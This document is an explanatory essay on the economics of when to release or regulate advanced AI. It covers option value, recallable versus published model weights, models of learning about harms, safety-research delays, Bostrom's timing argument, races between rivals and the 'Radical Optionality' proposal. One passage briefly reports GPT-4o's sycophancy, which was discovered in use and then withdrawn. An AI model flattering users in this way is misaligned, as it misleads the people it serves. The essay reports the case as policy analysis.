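Holding back is worth 20 more if the company learns the truth than if it learns nothing, so the quasi-option value is 20. The company gives up 10 to get it, and still ends up 10 better off than if it had released the model immediately. Michael Hanemann clarified in 1989 that quasi-option value is the value of information to someone who has kept the choice open. The 24 in the table already includes this value, so adding another 20 as a reward for caution would count it twice.

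If the truth emerges with probability q while the company waits, waiting is worth

24q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 20q

which exceeds 14 only when q is above one half. A pause with a 40% chance of settling the question is worth 12, so on these numbers the company would do better to release the model, even irrevocably. Caution pays only if waiting teaches people enough.

A recallable release is worth 34 if the recall always works, because the company collects the early gain and still avoids the later loss. If the recall works with probability r, the release is worth 14 + 20r, which beats waiting for a certain answer only when r is above one half. Even when the recall always works, the release is worse than waiting if a harmful model would do more than 50 of damage before the recall.

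For a model on the company's own servers, r may be close to one, but for published weights it is close to zero. This difference is the main argument for staged release, and it is why "release it and see" can be good advice for a hosted model and terrible advice for published weights.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Economic models of AI adoption disagree largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn simply as time passes. In their model, sectors can switch one by one from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes the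 planner more confident that none is coming, however many sectors have adopted the technology.

The best policy is to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and speed up as confidence grows. In one illustration, the chance that a disaster is coming at all is 20%, half of the affected sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. If the new technology improves faster, at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, it takes almost 60. Faster growth makes an eventual disaster worse, and it also makes the distant future matter more, so a short delay costs relatively little. (When damages are small, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.)

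The waits are this long partly because the planner learns slowly. A disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, so after 20 quiet years the estimated chance of one has fallen only from 20% to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their results, and note that people might learn things from early use that they would not learn just by waiting.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harms come to light only through real use. If adoption is reversible, this favours adopting AI sooner. Take a technology that yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but, if harmful, also does 5 of damage in each. Without learning, a planner should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 20%. If full use in the first period reveals the truth, the planner can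 drop a harmful technology before the second, so adoption is worth trying up to a probability of 33%. (The draft prints a formula that would put this limit at 50%, but it contains a wrong sign, and the working below it gives 33%.)

Gans also compares how learning affects early adoption under each pair of assumptions. An optimist is a planner who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist is one who would not.

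| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt sooner | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists may have reason to start sooner |
| From laboratory tests or the passage of time | No change | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists should change nothing |

Each model fits some AI cases. OpenAI discovered GPT-4o's sycophancy through use and could withdraw the update, and Gans favours speed in that situation. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice suits gpt-oss better, since OpenAI learned a good deal from its own tests before releasing the model irreversibly. Harms that appear only when millions of people use something irreversible are the hardest to deal with, because neither laboratory tests nor a safe trial will reveal them.

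Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company can scale a technology up but never down. It may know more than the regulator and may not bear all of the harm. Judged by the worst case, the regulator's best policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may have scaled by each date and changes as evidence arrives. If the company privately learns something worrying, it may choose to go slower than the limit, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this never leaves society worse off than the regulator's own plan would. Most of the problem remains, because the regulator still has to measure the scale of the technology, enforce the cap and work out what path it would choose itself.

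Tewari (2026) finds in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* that, for a single business, a limited pilot can beat both waiting and full deployment. The pilot beats waiting only when the skills staff gain are worth more than the pilot costs. Rapid progress in AI can be a reason to postpone full deployment, because a system installed today may capture little of the later improvement. In this model, the business cannot undo its spending on installation, and harm to outsiders is not included. Tewari works at a venture-capital firm, which may have an interest in companies trying AI.

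### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Waiting can give researchers time to make a system safer, as well as to find out how dangerous it is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines how much this added safety depends on the productivity of safety research. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.) In the paper's model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no AI capability by more than 12 months.

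In the main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months, so the deadline allows 30 months. Meeting the risk ceiling requires safety research to halve the risk nearly six times, which would take 17.2 months with all of the company's computing power. If safety research were half as productive, it would take over 34 months, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. One workable policy is to do the safety research first and then follow the usual development path. At the lowest research productivity for which this policy works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

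These figures, including the 75%, are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The figures are useful because they show how the best length of delay depends on how well safety research works. Someone who thinks safety research is nearly useless has no reason to want a short delay, though they may want a very long one.

Developers can also make AI safer without delaying new capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking computing power for safety research from customers instead of from research on more capable models. In the same scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% while every capability arrives on its original date. Slowing down also carries risk, because models already in use can do harm every month they run. If that risk is high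 enough, faster development can reduce the total risk.

### Deaths during a delay

Some losses from waiting are as irreversible as any model release. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) illustrates the same problem in climate policy. Carbon dioxide accumulates while a planner waits for better evidence, so acting early may be best if the evidence comes slowly.

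For AI, the most serious cost is that people die. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that AI far beyond human ability could cure most of what kills them, including ageing. Anyone who dies during a delay loses that chance for good. Bostrom therefore compares launching such a system to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch, an immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy when

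(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching, an option few people propose. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, the results are less extreme. If the initial risk is low, the best policy is usually to launch at once, and otherwise it is mostly to wait less than ten years. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the system soon becomes safe, and very slow progress also favours one because waiting gains little. In a more detailed version, it is often best to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for months or a few years while researchers test it. A policy that responds to their results does better than any fixed date. Many people who favour caution could accept a pause of this kind. But rivals may be closest behind just when the pause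 is due, and Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

One objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive now, which gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. He chose this limit deliberately, and the foreword to an online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* emphasises that an overall verdict would have to consider other factors. A reply in the comments on the paper, apparently by Bostrom, adds that he would not argue that this is the correct moral standpoint. The mathematician Olle Häggström still calls the position accelerationist and abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*.

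The death rate in the timing model also seems too high for short delays. The model gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, to match the 40 remaining years of life. With about 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the actual figure is about 62 million (170,000 a day). Most deaths are among the old, so during a delay of a year or two, roughly a third as many people would die as the model assumes. At the actual rate, about 0.8% of the people alive would die during a year's delay. Counting lives alone, that delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points at the model's rate.

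Even 0.8% is an enormous number of people, but that figure holds only if the AI would have saved everyone who dies in that year and a year's pause delays its medical benefits by a full year. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay sets progress back by only days, so some pauses may also delay the benefits only slightly. Less capable AI might also improve medicine in the meantime. Bostrom accepts that if effective anti-ageing treatments were coming anyway, waiting as long as 50 years might make sense.

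### Rivals and lasting rules

Waiting may achieve little if somebody else goes ahead. In the worked example, suppose a rival might release the same model while the first company waits. If the rival does, the company earns nothing and still suffers the harm, an expected loss of 20. If the probability of a rival release is s, waiting is worth 24 − 44s to the company, so it will prefer to release the model at once whenever s is above about 23%. Waiting is still better for society as a whole, because even if the rival releases the model, society gets the same 14 it would have got from the company's release.

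The conclusion changes if the rival is less careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that those most worried about a rival's weak safeguards have the strongest incentive to race, even when their own safety research is inadequate. Each side can believe it is reducing the danger even as the two together increase it. A developer's fear of losing its lead is therefore a real objection to pausing alone and an argument for agreements that also bind the rival.

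Restrictions can be hard to reverse as well. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that regulatory systems tend to persist once they are set up. They argue that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheaper nuclear energy would have prevented. Even the prospect of new rules can have an effect. Gans cites research in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% once it seemed that product liability might be extended.

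A badly chosen rule can also become outdated before anyone amends it. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that threshold would have taken a new law. Within months of the veto, DeepSeek released R1, which was close to the frontier, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

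The greater danger may be that licensing concentrates power. If only the largest companies could afford a licence to train advanced models, the requirement would protect them from competition, and they would lobby to keep it. A government that decides who may build such systems could also favour its allies or keep the best ones for itself. People who lose influence this way may never be able to reverse the decision.

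Governments can reduce these dangers by writing rules that expire unless the legislature renews them. A restriction that lapses after two years resembles a recallable trial, and any legislature can repeal a law more easily than a company can retrieve published weights. But letting a rule expire does not restore a lead that a country lost while the rule was in force, and an industry that benefits from a rule will be good at getting it renewed.

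### Disputed probabilities

The worked example favours waiting because it puts the probability of harm at 20%. If waiting is sure to reveal the truth, it costs the early gain and avoids the expected loss, so an immediate irrevocable release is better when

early gain > probability of harm × size of loss

If release offers a gain of 10 and risks a loss of 100, it is the better choice when the probability of harm is below 10%. If the loss is 1,000, the probability must be below 1%. People who consider the possible loss to be human extinction therefore need only a small probability of harm to justify waiting. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits might be just as large, because advanced AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

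Models that calculate an acceptable risk give very different answers. In one setting of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner would accept at most about a 0.3% chance that AI turns against people immediately. A more risk-averse planner often accepts none. In other settings the expected benefits are infinite, so the planner accepts any risk short of certainty. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more. Bostrom's 97% is several hundred times the 0.3%. Much of the disagreement comes from what the modellers value and how far into the future they count it, so better forecasts of the danger would not eliminate it.

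This is a good reason to distrust any policy that depends on one number. The probability still matters, because we should not expect someone who puts the risk at one in a million to agree about a pause with someone who puts it at one in two.

### "Radical Optionality"

Winter and Bullock propose measures that they think both of these people should support. Governments would avoid restricting AI development for now and spend heavily on becoming able to regulate it well later. The proposal rests on four assumptions:

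- There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity to provide it takes years.

A web preview of *Radical Optionality* also assumes that the benefits of such AI will probably outweigh its risks. The full essay doesn't list this assumption, so pessimists can accept its argument more easily.

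Companies would publish their safety policies and report their more sensitive information to the government in confidence, and independent auditors would later check both. The law would protect employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a rule. Government agencies would test models and share results with close allies. Some rules would take effect only when a specified danger appeared, and agencies could update definitions such as "frontier model" without waiting for a new law.

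Winter and Bullock expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost. They estimate that an abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. This estimate leaves out the work of preparing the email's contents, though the companies already do much of it. Winter and Bullock also concede that disclosures can expose trade secrets, that whistleblower laws can attract frivolous lawsuits, and that giving agencies more power can weaken democratic control.

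They are less careful about public money. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit, because even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be worth a thousand times its cost. Almost any proposal could pass that test, but governments would still have to choose between them because the measures would compete for the same few experts and the same legislators' attention.

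The plan won't satisfy people who want the state to stay out. Winter and Bullock cite Adam Thierer, who favours "permissionless innovation" under existing laws and voluntary standards. Someone with that view could reasonably expect an agency with staff, information and emergency powers to use them. Nor will the plan satisfy people who think the danger is close, because companies can carry on as before while governments prepare. Winter and Bullock reply that sweeping bans have no realistic chance of passing soon, so people who want them should support these measures in the meantime. This is sensible political advice, but it doesn't reduce the risk of waiting.

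What the plan adds can be seen by breaking up r, the chance that a recall works:

r = chance of noticing the harm × chance that someone with authority acts × chance that the action still works

If these are 80%, 50% and 100%, r is 40% and the recallable release in the worked example is worth 22. Better reporting and testing would raise the first figure, and clearer powers would raise the second. Bostrom notes, however, that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to respond to them. If both figures rose to 90%, r would be 81% and the release would be worth about 30.

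The plan does much less for the third figure. Standards for protecting weights would help against theft, but once a company has published a dangerous model, that figure is close to zero and the release is worth 14 again, however good the government's information is. The same could happen to a halt if chips spread and training gets cheaper, as Barnett warns in *The Closing Window*. To keep the third figure high, a government would have to impose restrictions before knowing whether they are necessary, for instance by requiring tests before a company publishes its most capable weights. Companies would bear some of the burden, and Winter and Bullock designed their plan largely to avoid such burdens.
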